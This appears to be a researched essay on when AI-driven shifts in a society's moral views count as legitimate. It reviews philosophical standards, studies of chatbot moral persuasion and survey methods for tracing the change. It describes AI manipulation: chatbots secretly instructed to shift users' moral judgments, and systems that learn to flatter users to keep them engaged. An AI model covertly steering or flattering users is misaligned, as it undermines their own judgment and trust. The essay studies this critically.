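# When AI changes a society's moral views: standards for judging the change legitimate

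## What does it mean for a change in moral views to be legitimate?

People ask chatbots moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, how much to give up for an ageing parent, or whether a law is fair, and the answers often lean one way or another. If enough people consult the same few chatbots for long enough, a whole society may shift in what it judges right, wrong, permitted or important. Some of its members may then object that the society did not change its own mind. A change in moral views is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, so assessing this objection requires a standard for which ways are acceptable.

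Technology has changed moral views before, so the fact that AI changes them cannot by itself make the change illegitimate. In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, Van de Poel and Kudina (2022) draw on the American philosopher John Dewey to explain how this happens. A new technology puts people in an unsettling situation that their existing values do not resolve. They work out what is at stake, try a solution, and come away with slightly different values. Assisted reproduction, for example, created new expectations about who may have children. Glass office doors led office workers to expect transparency and value privacy less. Few people would find that change outrageous, even though hardly anyone chose it.

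### Correctness, acceptance and process

We can ask three questions about the view that a doctor may help a dying patient end her life: whether it is correct, whether people accept it, and whether they came to hold it in an acceptable way. Legitimacy, as the word is used here, concerns the third question. Its answer can easily differ from the answers to the other two. A regime could frighten its citizens into condemning slavery, and they would then hold a correct view for a terrible reason. A jury of careful, well-informed people can also reason its way to a mistake.

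Acceptance causes the most confusion, because many political scientists use "legitimacy" to mean acceptance. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) follows the political theorist David Beetham in defining power as legitimate, in the sociological sense, when the people subject to it widely believe that it is exercised rightfully. Surveys can measure that belief, but it is a poor test of legitimacy when the power in question can change beliefs. If chatbots can change what people think about assisted dying, they can presumably also change what people think about chatbots, and would then have helped produce any high approval rating they received.

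There is also some direct evidence that approval is a poor guide. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to find ones that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those the researchers flagged as moderately or severely risky had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A thumbs-up records how someone felt at the time, and some of these users may have wanted to defer, but the result is still a reason not to treat satisfaction as proof that the process was sound.

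A correct result is also not enough to make a change in moral views legitimate. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a system that sorts welfare claims correctly but is still flawed, because claimants have no real means of challenging the rule it applies.

A standard for the process is useful mainly because people disagree about which moral views are correct, and the disagreement shows no sign of ending. Someone who thinks assisted dying is murder and someone who thinks it is a right will never agree on whether a rise in support is good news, but they might agree that it would be wrong to bring the rise about by lying. Similarly, the losing side in an election can accept the count without accepting the winner's programme. People disagree about processes too. A believer who regards scripture as the proper source of moral knowledge will not be reassured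 to hear that a change came from independent reflection. But the disagreement about processes seems narrower than the disagreement about moral views, and that is enough to make a standard for the process worth attempting.

### Three people who come to love jazz

Nora Ammann, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), set out an account of legitimate value change in 2023. By value change she means a change in what a person cares about, rather than a correction of their factual beliefs. She also looks at process because judging whether someone's new values are better than the old ones requires values to judge by, and those are what changed. The person may now approve of a result they would have deplored before the change, and there is no neutral standpoint for deciding which judgment is right.

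Her argument considers three people who come to love jazz, a taste that nobody thinks is morally good or bad. Any moral difference among the three cases must therefore come from how each person acquired the taste.

Daniel finds jazz dull. He went to a concert with a friend who loves it and slept through parts of the evening. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to concentrate. Slowly the music begins to sound different to him, and he comes to love it as his friend does.

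Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz. The cult uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love the music, and Elsa comes to love it.

Finley has no opinion about jazz. A video platform's recommender system, the software that chooses what to show next, shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz, goes to concerts and reads books about it.

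Ammann proposes that Daniel's case differs from Elsa's in self-determination, which is how far the person directed the process and remained able to slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel acted on an inkling of a value he could not yet fully grasp, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration, and he could have given up on any evening. On this account, Elsa's change is not legitimate even if she went to her first meetings freely, because the cult's methods then exploited her psychology in ways that left her little power to direct what followed or to leave.

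Ammann admits that Finley's case is unclear, with features of both legitimate and illegitimate change. Finley had no inkling to pursue and passively took in whatever arrived. The platform's commercial interests shaped what it showed, and such platforms can foster compulsive viewing, which weakens a person's ability to step back and change direction. But nobody drugged Finley or prevented Finley from leaving. Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees and does not claim that every change is either legitimate or illegitimate. She offers self-determination as a starting point that she would like to test against parenting and education. Those would be severe tests, because a small child neither directs her moral upbringing nor can halt it, yet most people think a decent upbringing is legitimate.

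Most people can see what is wrong with the cult without a theory. Finley's case is harder, and it is the one that most resembles using a chatbot. A chatbot user is more active than Finley because she asks the questions, but she is usually asking about something else, such as her father's treatment, and the answer comes with a moral leaning. Self-determination is a matter of degree here, and Ammann's account does not specify how much is enough.

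Sharma and colleagues use a related idea, disempowerment. An interaction disempowers a person if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less true to her own values, or her actions less in line with them. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows the facts and cares about the forest, but while talking with an AI assistant she comes under a pressure she does not notice and adopts the view that economic needs should come first. They argue that an AI that replaces the user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering her, even if the intention is good. This account fits the forest case well, but it is harder to apply when the person's values are themselves changing, because one must then decide whether "her own values" are those she held before the conversation or after it. Sharma and colleagues regard values as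 something each person has to discover, which allows for a case like Daniel's but does not obviously help us judge whether Finley's change was discovery or capture.

One reader objected to Ammann that a good enough result can excuse a bad process, and many people will share that objection. Suppose a person would endorse a change now, and a wiser and better-informed version of her would too, but she can't turn back once it has begun. The reader compared this to a hanging bridge on which stopping halfway is dangerous. Such a change would fail the test of course correction but might still be acceptable.

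Ammann grants that the example has force, since people do sometimes gain by binding themselves. She replies that the objection can't rely on a wiser self, because there may be several such selves, who disagree, and nobody knows what any of them would accept. She also admits that a person who held to her standard would have to refuse to press a button that would magically make everyone on earth peaceful, unless everyone affected had some way to back out. Ammann accepts this because she thinks giving up the standard risks much worse. This argument from caution does not show that the peaceful world would be bad. Its strength is that almost everyone who wants to remake other people's values is confident that those people's wiser selves would be grateful.

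### Kinds of influence

Self-determination concerns the person whose views change. Philosophers also classify what the influencer does, and usually distinguish at least four kinds of influence. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should support her dying father's wish to end his life.

In rational persuasion, the chatbot gives her reasons for and against respecting her father's wish, which she can weigh for herself. Philosophers generally find this unobjectionable, though sound reasons can still do harm. Farbod Akhlaghi has argued that even offering sound reasons may be intrusive when the choice will change who a person is.

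Manipulation bypasses a person's judgment or exploits its weaknesses. A chatbot might dwell on how tired a user must be, because exhausted people agree more readily. Accounts differ on what manipulation requires, including whether it has to be hidden. The developer need not intend it. If training rewards a system for keeping users engaged, the system may come to flatter them because flattery works.

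Deception produces a false belief, for instance by convincing a woman that no drug could relieve her father's pain. Language models state falsehoods fluently, but whether they can intend to mislead is disputed, so some of their false statements may be better described as errors.

Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative, typically because of a threat. Unlike victims of manipulation or deception, victims of coercion usually know it is happening.

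The boundaries are not firm, since some philosophers count deception as a form of manipulation and others count manipulation as a form of deception. A more serious difficulty is that much ordinary influence doesn't fit well into any of the four categories. A chatbot may mention the father's autonomy first and the value of life fourth, or treat one consideration as obvious and another as a matter of opinion. It could do this while saying only true things and giving only real reasons. It is hard to tell from one conversation whether this kind of slant bypasses her judgment or merely informs it, and harder still when everyone else is getting the same slant.

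### How one default reaches a whole population

A model default is the way a model answers moral questions when the user has given no special instructions. Developers first train a model on a large body of text. They then adjust it, as Sharma and colleagues explain, with human ratings of its answers and often with material generated from a written specification of how it should behave. The resulting leanings reach everyone who uses the model. A doctor with firm opinions about assisted dying affects her own patients, and a colleague may hold the opposite view. By contrast, a model's default can favor the same view across millions of conversations, even though the wording varies from user to user, and a single update can change that leaning in all of them.

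AI systems now have very large audiences. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users in total, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini passed one billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*, a count that includes use of the app across Google's products. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini gained 350 million of those users in a year. The two totals cannot be added, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both.

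Use is also concentrated in a few products. *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (Novak, 2026) reports polling by the Pew Research Center in which about half of American adults used chatbots and a quarter used them daily. Among adults, 44% used ChatGPT, 24% used Gemini and 17% used Microsoft's Copilot. Every other product had fewer users.

Wide use of chatbots does not prove that they influence people's views. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults said they had done so, so people evidently do not treat chatbots as authorities on politics. But chatbots can also convey moral leanings when they answer questions that are not about politics, as with the woman whose father was dying.

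This influence is diffuse. It comes from very many small interactions, none of which accounts for the overall result, so it is easy to miss. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations and found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand, which suggests that flagrant cases are rare. But for privacy reasons they could examine only single transcripts, and a mild tilt present in every conversation would not register as severe in any of them.

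### Candidate standards, and a case to try them on

Self-determination is one of several proposed standards. A stricter standard counts a change as legitimate only if people reached the new view through considerations that actually bear on it. Advocates of transparency ask whether people knew that an AI was influencing them, and in what direction. Reflective endorsement means that people still approve of their changed view after considering how they came by it, while consent must be given before the change begins. Reversibility requires that a person or a society could still go back, and Ammann adds that preventing a legitimate change is also a wrong. Those who stress plural sources want many independent advisers, so that no one company's leaning prevails by default. A deliberative standard requires citizens to have tested the new view against one another's objections. Democratic authorization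 depends on who set the AI's leaning and whether the people subject to it gave their permission through a fair procedure that lets them withdraw it. Most of these ideas developed around the relationship between a patient and a doctor, or a citizen and a state, and it is an open question whether they apply to each conversation or to the whole social process.

An invented case will help to compare them. Most adults in a country consult one of three chatbots, and over five years support for assisted dying rises by 12 percentage points. None of the three companies set out to change opinion. When users talk about illness and old age, each chatbot by default gives somewhat more weight to the patient's wishes than the country's people did at the start. The medical information is accurate, users know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who asks for the opposing case gets a fair version of it.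 Over the same years the population has aged and a neighbouring country has changed its law, so pollsters cannot tell how much of the rise the chatbots caused.

A rise of 12 points in five years requires only a net 24 adults in every thousand to change sides each year. No one in this country lied to the people who changed sides or threatened them. They started the conversations themselves and could end them at any time, though hardly any had set out to reconsider assisted dying. Several million people are in the same position as Finley.

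Suppose the defaults had leaned towards the protection of life instead, and support had fallen by 12 points rather than risen, with everything else the same. A standard for judging the process has to give the same result in both cases. Anyone who is alarmed by only one of the two changes is judging whether the new view is correct.

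## Has AI been shown to change people's moral views?

Conversations with AI can change people's moral judgments, and in one experiment part of the change remained two weeks later. But in most experiments that found such changes, researchers had instructed the model to argue from a particular outlook or in a particular direction. There is less evidence about chatbots without such instructions. One experiment found a shift that disappeared within the same session, and another found no shift.

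### Rules against consequences

Two 2026 experiments directly test whether AI changes people's moral views. In the larger one, reported in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to reason as a deontologist and another to reason as a utilitarian. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they might do, while utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that does most for overall well-being.

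Counting how often a person refuses to cause harm doesn't show how far they lean towards either outlook. Someone who refuses to torture a prisoner to find a bomb may care a great deal about not torturing people, or may care rather little about the people the bomb would kill. Lyu and colleagues therefore used process dissociation, a method published by the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski in 2013, which compares answers to two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, harming someone would bring a greater benefit, so the two outlooks disagree. In a congruent dilemma, a similar harm would achieve too little to be worth it, such as torturing the prisoner to prevent some graffiti, so both outlooks reject it. Someone who cares only about the rule against torture will refuse in both cases, while someone who cares about consequences will treat the bomb and the graffiti differently.

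Let C be the share of congruent dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, and I the share of incongruent ones. Her utilitarian inclination U and deontological inclination D are then:

U = C − I

D = I / (1 − U)

The underlying model assumes that consequences determine a person's answer with probability U, and that when they don't, the person rejects the harm on principle with probability D. Someone who rejects the harm in nine of ten congruent dilemmas and five of ten incongruent ones has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83. U and D can both be high, which a simple count of answers would not show. D can't be calculated for anyone who gives the utilitarian answer every time, because U is then 1 and the formula for D divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five such people across their two studies.

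In Study 1, 124 people answered 20 dilemmas, ten of each kind, on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and then judged it again. Two weeks after that they answered the same 20 dilemmas alone.

Just after the conversations, the group with the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination than the group with the utilitarian chatbot. This difference is large enough that the average member of the first group scored higher than roughly four in five members of the second. The group with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73, so more than half of each remained.

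Study 1 had no group that went without AI. It assigned people to the chatbots at random, so the two groups can still be compared, but that comparison doesn't measure how far either chatbot moved people from the views they would otherwise have held. Answering the same dilemmas repeatedly might itself change the answers. Repetition is unlikely to explain all of the change, because each chatbot raised only the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged.

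The repeated dilemmas are a bigger problem for the claim that the change lasted. Lyu and colleagues interpret the two-week result as a sign that participants had internalised the principles. But a participant might simply remember deciding that it was wrong to torture the prisoner, without becoming more deontological about cases she had never discussed. New dilemmas at the follow-up would have helped to distinguish remembered answers from internalised principles.

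In Study 2, Lyu and colleagues added a control group, assigning 274 Americans to the deontological chatbot, the utilitarian chatbot or no chatbot. Compared with people who worked alone, those who used the deontological chatbot had a stronger deontological inclination (d = 0.77) and a weaker utilitarian one (d = −0.75). The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67) and left deontological inclination unchanged. Each chatbot can therefore shift people's moral inclinations by itself, at least while they complete the questionnaire, but Study 2 had no follow-up to test whether the shifts last.

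Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological chatbot strengthened participants' deontological inclination, which lowered their willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies and their agreement with ten of them. They suggest that people who are anxious not to do wrong prefer to leave the law unchanged. Agreement with legalising assisted dying fell by an estimated 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

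These figures are indirect effects, which multiply how much the chatbot changed people's deontological inclination by how closely that inclination goes with opposition to the policy. Because people were assigned at random, the first quantity can be attributed to the chatbot. The second is a correlation among people who may also differ in religion, age and much else. The main results don't show whether people who had used the deontological chatbot supported assisted dying less, on average, than people who had used none.

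### A chatbot that pushed towards the middle

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used more ordinary cases. They asked 53 people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each rating, participants had a five-minute conversation and then rated the same act again.

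In four of the eight rounds, participants discussed the act with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgment. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as the pressure the person was under. If the rating was below 5, it stressed factors such as foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. In the other four rounds, participants talked with a second chatbot about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven people rated all eight acts again about two weeks later.

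| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards a stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatted about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row has fewer people because not everyone gave a rating low enough for the chatbot to push up. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and grew stronger. Their own figures make the growth doubtful, because the ratings two weeks later did not differ significantly, in either direction, from those just after the conversation.

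Whether the effect lasted at all is a more serious question. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but such ratings tend to move that way anyway, through regression to the mean. An unusually high rating is often high partly by chance, because of a misread sentence or a bad mood, so the next one is likely to be lower. The bottom row does not rule this out, because it averages high and low ratings together and their movements cancel. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a similar design, with a model that nearly always argued against the participant's starting position, and warns that before-and-after change in such a design is not a clean causal estimate of persuasion.

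To address this problem, Teng and colleagues split the unrelated chats by whether they followed ratings above or below 5. Their finding holds over the five minutes of a conversation. Ratings moved when the chatbot pushed and did not move significantly in the matching unrelated chats, although the difference for the lenient direction was only just significant (p = 0.045).

Teng and colleagues' check on the two-week result is much weaker, because it starts from the ratings just after the conversation instead of the original ones. Over the following fortnight, the high ratings in the unrelated chats fell significantly, which they put down to regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed low. They treat this as evidence that persuasion lasted, but it means the gap between the two sets of ratings was closing. The check doesn't test whether ratings fell further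 from first to last when the chatbot had pushed than when it had not, which is the comparison needed. For the stricter direction, the difference over the fortnight was not significant.

Only the persuasive chatbot discussed the act, so some of the movement might come from spending five minutes thinking about the act rather than from the chatbot's persuasion. Teng and colleagues stress that the same people became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, but in both cases they moved towards the middle of the scale, as people might after hearing that a matter is more complicated than they thought. A third chatbot that discussed the act without pushing a view would have shown how much of the movement came from persuasion.

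They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. Their evidence is that participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. These ratings don't measure awareness, because a person can notice that someone is trying to change her mind and still like him, and it is unclear what it means to rate a conversation about cats as convincing. Participants may well have noticed nothing, but finding out would require asking them.

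Judgments about punishment moved less than judgments about immorality. Just after the conversations, the overall effect on punishment judgments was modest, and two weeks later it was gone.

### Bare verdicts, reasons and resistance

AI can influence people's moral judgments even without a conversation. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment in which 1,269 people read a short piece of advice from ChatGPT, then judged whether it was right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. When the advice favoured pushing, 70% judged that pushing was right, compared with 27% when it opposed pushing. When the advice gave a verdict without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Advice attributed to a human moral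 adviser had about the same effect. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a horrible choice welcome any way out of it.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found that reasons did matter. Its 165 participants in Russia judged 18 moral dilemmas. Some did so in a group with six people secretly working for the researchers, four of whom always answered before the participant. Others first heard a supposed AI, which was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice. In 12 of the dilemmas, the group or the "AI" gave answers that most people reject. The "AI" had relatively little influence when it gave only an answer, but about as much as the unanimous group when it added a sentence or two of philosophical justification. The experiments differ in too many ways to be sure why their results disagree. One possible reason is that Krügel and colleagues used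 a single dilemma on which advice was already known to work unusually well, whereas Venerina and colleagues used 18 and had the "AI" contradict common opinion in most of them.

Value-laden persuasion can also backfire on some people even when it works on average. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with a neutral chatbot or with one that framed accurate information to favour lower or higher spending. On average, the framed chatbots moved people's preferences in the intended direction. But about a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, and those who resisted became more attached to their original positions. The study measured a policy preference rather than a moral judgment,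 and 178 of the 514 people recruited did not finish or did not qualify.

### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

Experiments with instructed models show what someone who controls a chatbot's instructions could do with it. They are much less informative about the assisted dying case, where no company set out to change opinion and each chatbot gave somewhat more weight to the patient's wishes. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots argued from a single principle through 20 dilemmas in a row, which few ordinary users will experience. But ordinary users may come back every day for years, which nobody in these experiments did.

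In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied AI in conditions closer to ordinary use. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people in real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before writing, most participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed list of considerations written by AI.

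Afterwards, people who had talked with a chatbot gave more priority to personal values, especially achievement and power, relative to social values such as caring for others. Compared with the readers, they had shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51), and all three chatbots shifted them in much the same direction. The difference had disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI. How favourably people rated the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted, which is another reason not to infer much about influence from such ratings.

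Forbidding a chatbot to recommend anything therefore may not make its effect neutral. But the people who talked with the chatbot also spent about four minutes longer on the dilemma than the readers did, and extra thought about someone else's career might by itself raise the priority of ambition. A shift that fades before the next task is also too brief to count as value change, though it could still matter to someone who makes her decision before it fades.

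Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no effect of advice on how much people gave to charity. Participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, those who discussed it with another participant gave £28.30, and those who received no advice gave £30.40. None of the differences was statistically significant, even though people found the chatbot's advice far more convincing than the human advice (d = 0.91).

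The advice suggests why. When asked directly how to divide the money, the model gave all £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations where it suggested a figure, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model accommodated the person it was talking to. If so, a model's answers to a moral questionnaire may be a poor guide to what it will tell users, and it may express a strong default view much more weakly in conversation.

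The AI's instructions seem to make a large difference. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate by stressing how much good their money would do, and it raised more in real donations than professional canvassers did. But giving is an imperfect measure of moral views. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Maier and colleagues' participants might therefore have changed their minds about charity but still kept the money, and Teng and colleagues' participants might have changed only their ratings.

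A null result in a few hundred people is also compatible with a shift that would matter across a country. The imagined 12-point rise in support for assisted dying needed a net 24 adults in every thousand to change sides each year. If about half of people supported it at the start, an experiment would need nearly 7,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, compared with the about 140 per group that Maier and colleagues had.

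## Can a shift in public moral attitudes be traced to AI?

A shift in public moral attitudes probably can't be traced to AI with existing surveys. Repeated surveys would easily detect a 12-point rise in support for assisted dying, like the one in the imagined country, but they wouldn't show what caused it. If AI's contribution were as small as the experiments suggest it could be, an ordinary poll wouldn't detect it.

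### How researchers track moral views

Much of the evidence on moral change in the United States comes from the General Social Survey, whose interviewers have asked new samples of adults many of the same questions since 1972. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, report that the share who called sex between two adults of the same sex "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018, with almost all of the rise coming after 1990.

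Public opinion can change even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. To separate this generational replacement from changes of mind, Kranjac and Wagmiller used a method devised by the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh. It fits a simple regression to all the survey answers:

approval = a + b × survey year + c × birth year

Here b is the yearly change in approval among people born in the same year. Multiplying b by the length of the period gives the part of the trend due to people changing their minds. The coefficient c is the difference in approval between people born one year apart. Multiplying c by the rise in the average birth year between the first and last surveys gives the part due to replacement.

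Between 1973 and 2018, changes of mind added 27.2 points to acceptance and replacement added 17.4. But from 1973 to 1991, replacement added 4.8 points while people already in the population became less accepting by 4.6, so the total hardly moved. A flat national average can therefore hide two opposing changes, and AI could be a cause of one of them.

The method can't isolate AI's effect, because the "change of mind" part includes everything that affected adults over the period, from court rulings to television. It also includes some effects of growing older, which no regression of this kind can fully separate from the rest, since age is the survey year minus the birth year. In the long run, the method might count some of AI's influence as generational replacement. If a teenager works out her view of assisted dying with a chatbot and first answers a survey at 18, her answer is counted as part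 of a new generation's views. This may matter most for subjects that people avoid discussing. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) compared 56 survey questions in eight countries and found that replacement seems to account for more of the change on sensitive issues.

### How often adults change their minds for good

To find out whether particular people have changed their views, researchers use panels, which question the same people several times. Surveys that draw a fresh sample each time can't show this. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) examines 183 survey measures from panels that the General Social Survey ran between 2006 and 2014. Each panel interviewed people three times over four years.

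Suppose a woman answers the same question in 2008, 2010 and 2012. If she changed her mind for good after the first interview, her 2010 answer should predict her 2012 answer better than her 2008 answer does. If she has a settled view and her answers vary randomly around it, the two earlier answers should predict the third equally well.

Most questions fitted the second pattern better. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), a follow-up, used a different statistical method and analysed each question separately in each panel, which gave 536 sets of data. Settled views fitted best in 71% of them and lasting change in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Vaisey and Kiley conclude that lasting change in adults is fairly rare and seems confined to major public events. In the earlier study, some questions about gay rights were exceptions,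 at a time when many political leaders were changing their positions.

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used longer panels from five countries and found more change. People changed persistently over their lives, but these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people.

This research gives some reason to doubt that chatbots are quickly changing adults' moral views, but its methods are poorly suited to detecting the kind of change that an AI model's default answers might cause across its users. Kiley and Vaisey warn that their test does not detect a shock that pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, because the intercept in their statistical model absorbs it. A default that moved all users slightly towards respecting patients' wishes would be roughly that kind of shock. Their panels also ended eight years before ChatGPT appeared.

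### How large a survey would have to be

A calculation with invented inputs shows the scale of the problem. Suppose 10% of adults discuss assisted dying with a model, their support rises by 4 percentage points on average, and half of that shift lasts. National support then rises by

0.10 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.2 percentage points.

A survey of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points when opinion is evenly divided, more than twelve times the shift. Comparing two such surveys is harder still, because both contain sampling error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points at the usual 5% significance level, each survey would need

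n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.002² ≈ 980,000 people.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the 80% chance of detection, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split. The same shift repeated every year for five years would add up to one percentage point, and detecting that would still take about 39,000 people in each survey.

Two of the inputs are roughly in line with experiments in which researchers told a model to persuade people. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that supporters of Kamala Harris moved almost four points towards Donald Trump on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for him. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later, so assuming that half remains may be slightly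 too high. The 10% is a guess. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 42% of American adults used chatbots to search for information, but that figure doesn't measure how many discuss any one moral issue with them.

Ordinary polls could easily detect the imagined 12-point rise. At 2.4 points a year, it would be somewhat faster than the rise in acceptance of same-sex relations after 2004, which Kranjac and Wagmiller put at 1.9 points a year. But if chatbots caused only 0.2 of the 12 points, no ordinary poll could distinguish their contribution from the effects of an ageing population and a neighbour's new law.

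### Comparisons that might isolate AI

Comparing opinion before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would be a poor start, because it could attribute to ChatGPT a change that was already under way. Downey (2023) notes a Gallup report from that year that fewer Americans called same-sex relations morally acceptable, after a rise from 2001 to 2022. But Downey also shows in *Sexual morality* that opposition in the General Social Survey had fallen by almost 50 points in 30 years and has risen slightly since 2020, so the reversal may have begun before the launch.

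Comparing users with non-users avoids this problem but introduces self-selection, because people choose whether and when to start using a chatbot. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) faced the same difficulty in studying how ChatGPT affected households' use of ordinary search engines, since a household may start using ChatGPT because its needs have changed, and those needs also affect how it searches. Similarly, a woman whose father falls ill may start using a chatbot and start thinking about assisted dying in the same month. With enough cases like hers, new users would seem to change their views more than other people even if the chatbot had no influence.

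It helps to find a change in access that users didn't choose. The same study used February 5, 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search function to people without an account. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used a staggered launch. Change.org, a petition website, gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it gave the tool to users in Australia. Researchers can compare how much petitions changed in the first three countries with how much they changed in Australia over the same weeks. Eleven weeks is long enough to see changes in how people write petitions, but probably too short to see a lasting change in moral views. A longer gap would leave more time for an election or a court case to move opinion in one country but not another.

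Outages and bans take away access to AI, but most outages are too brief to affect moral views, and people often find ways around bans. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizable drop in output after Italy blocked ChatGPT that year, but output soon recovered as Italian users got around the block.

The 2026 school bans are more promising candidates. New York's public schools banned AI for students through the eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year (ABC News, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*, 2026). The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total (Klein, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, 2026). Los Angeles imposed its own moratorium the same week. Researchers could compare New York's eighth graders with its ninth graders, who are only a year older and may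 still use AI at school. But students can change a lot in a year at that age, and they can use chatbots at home, where they may be more likely to ask moral questions than in class. The bans also may not last. New York blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, but its schools chancellor was ready to embrace it by May (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026).

Randomly assigning people to different chatbots for a long period deals with self-selection. Kalla (2026) did this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Some used an ordinary chatbot, while others used one that quietly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A third group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by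 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Kalla infers that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into persuasive conversations. Kalla's study is the best evidence so far that laboratory effects shrink in everyday use, and it counts against any confident claim that chatbots are transforming public opinion. It is less informative about model defaults, because the comparison group also used an ordinary chatbot, and any influence from its defaults would affect both groups and cancel out. Testing a default requires a comparison group that uses a chatbot with a different leaning or no chatbot at all, and it would be hard to keep people away from chatbots for five years.

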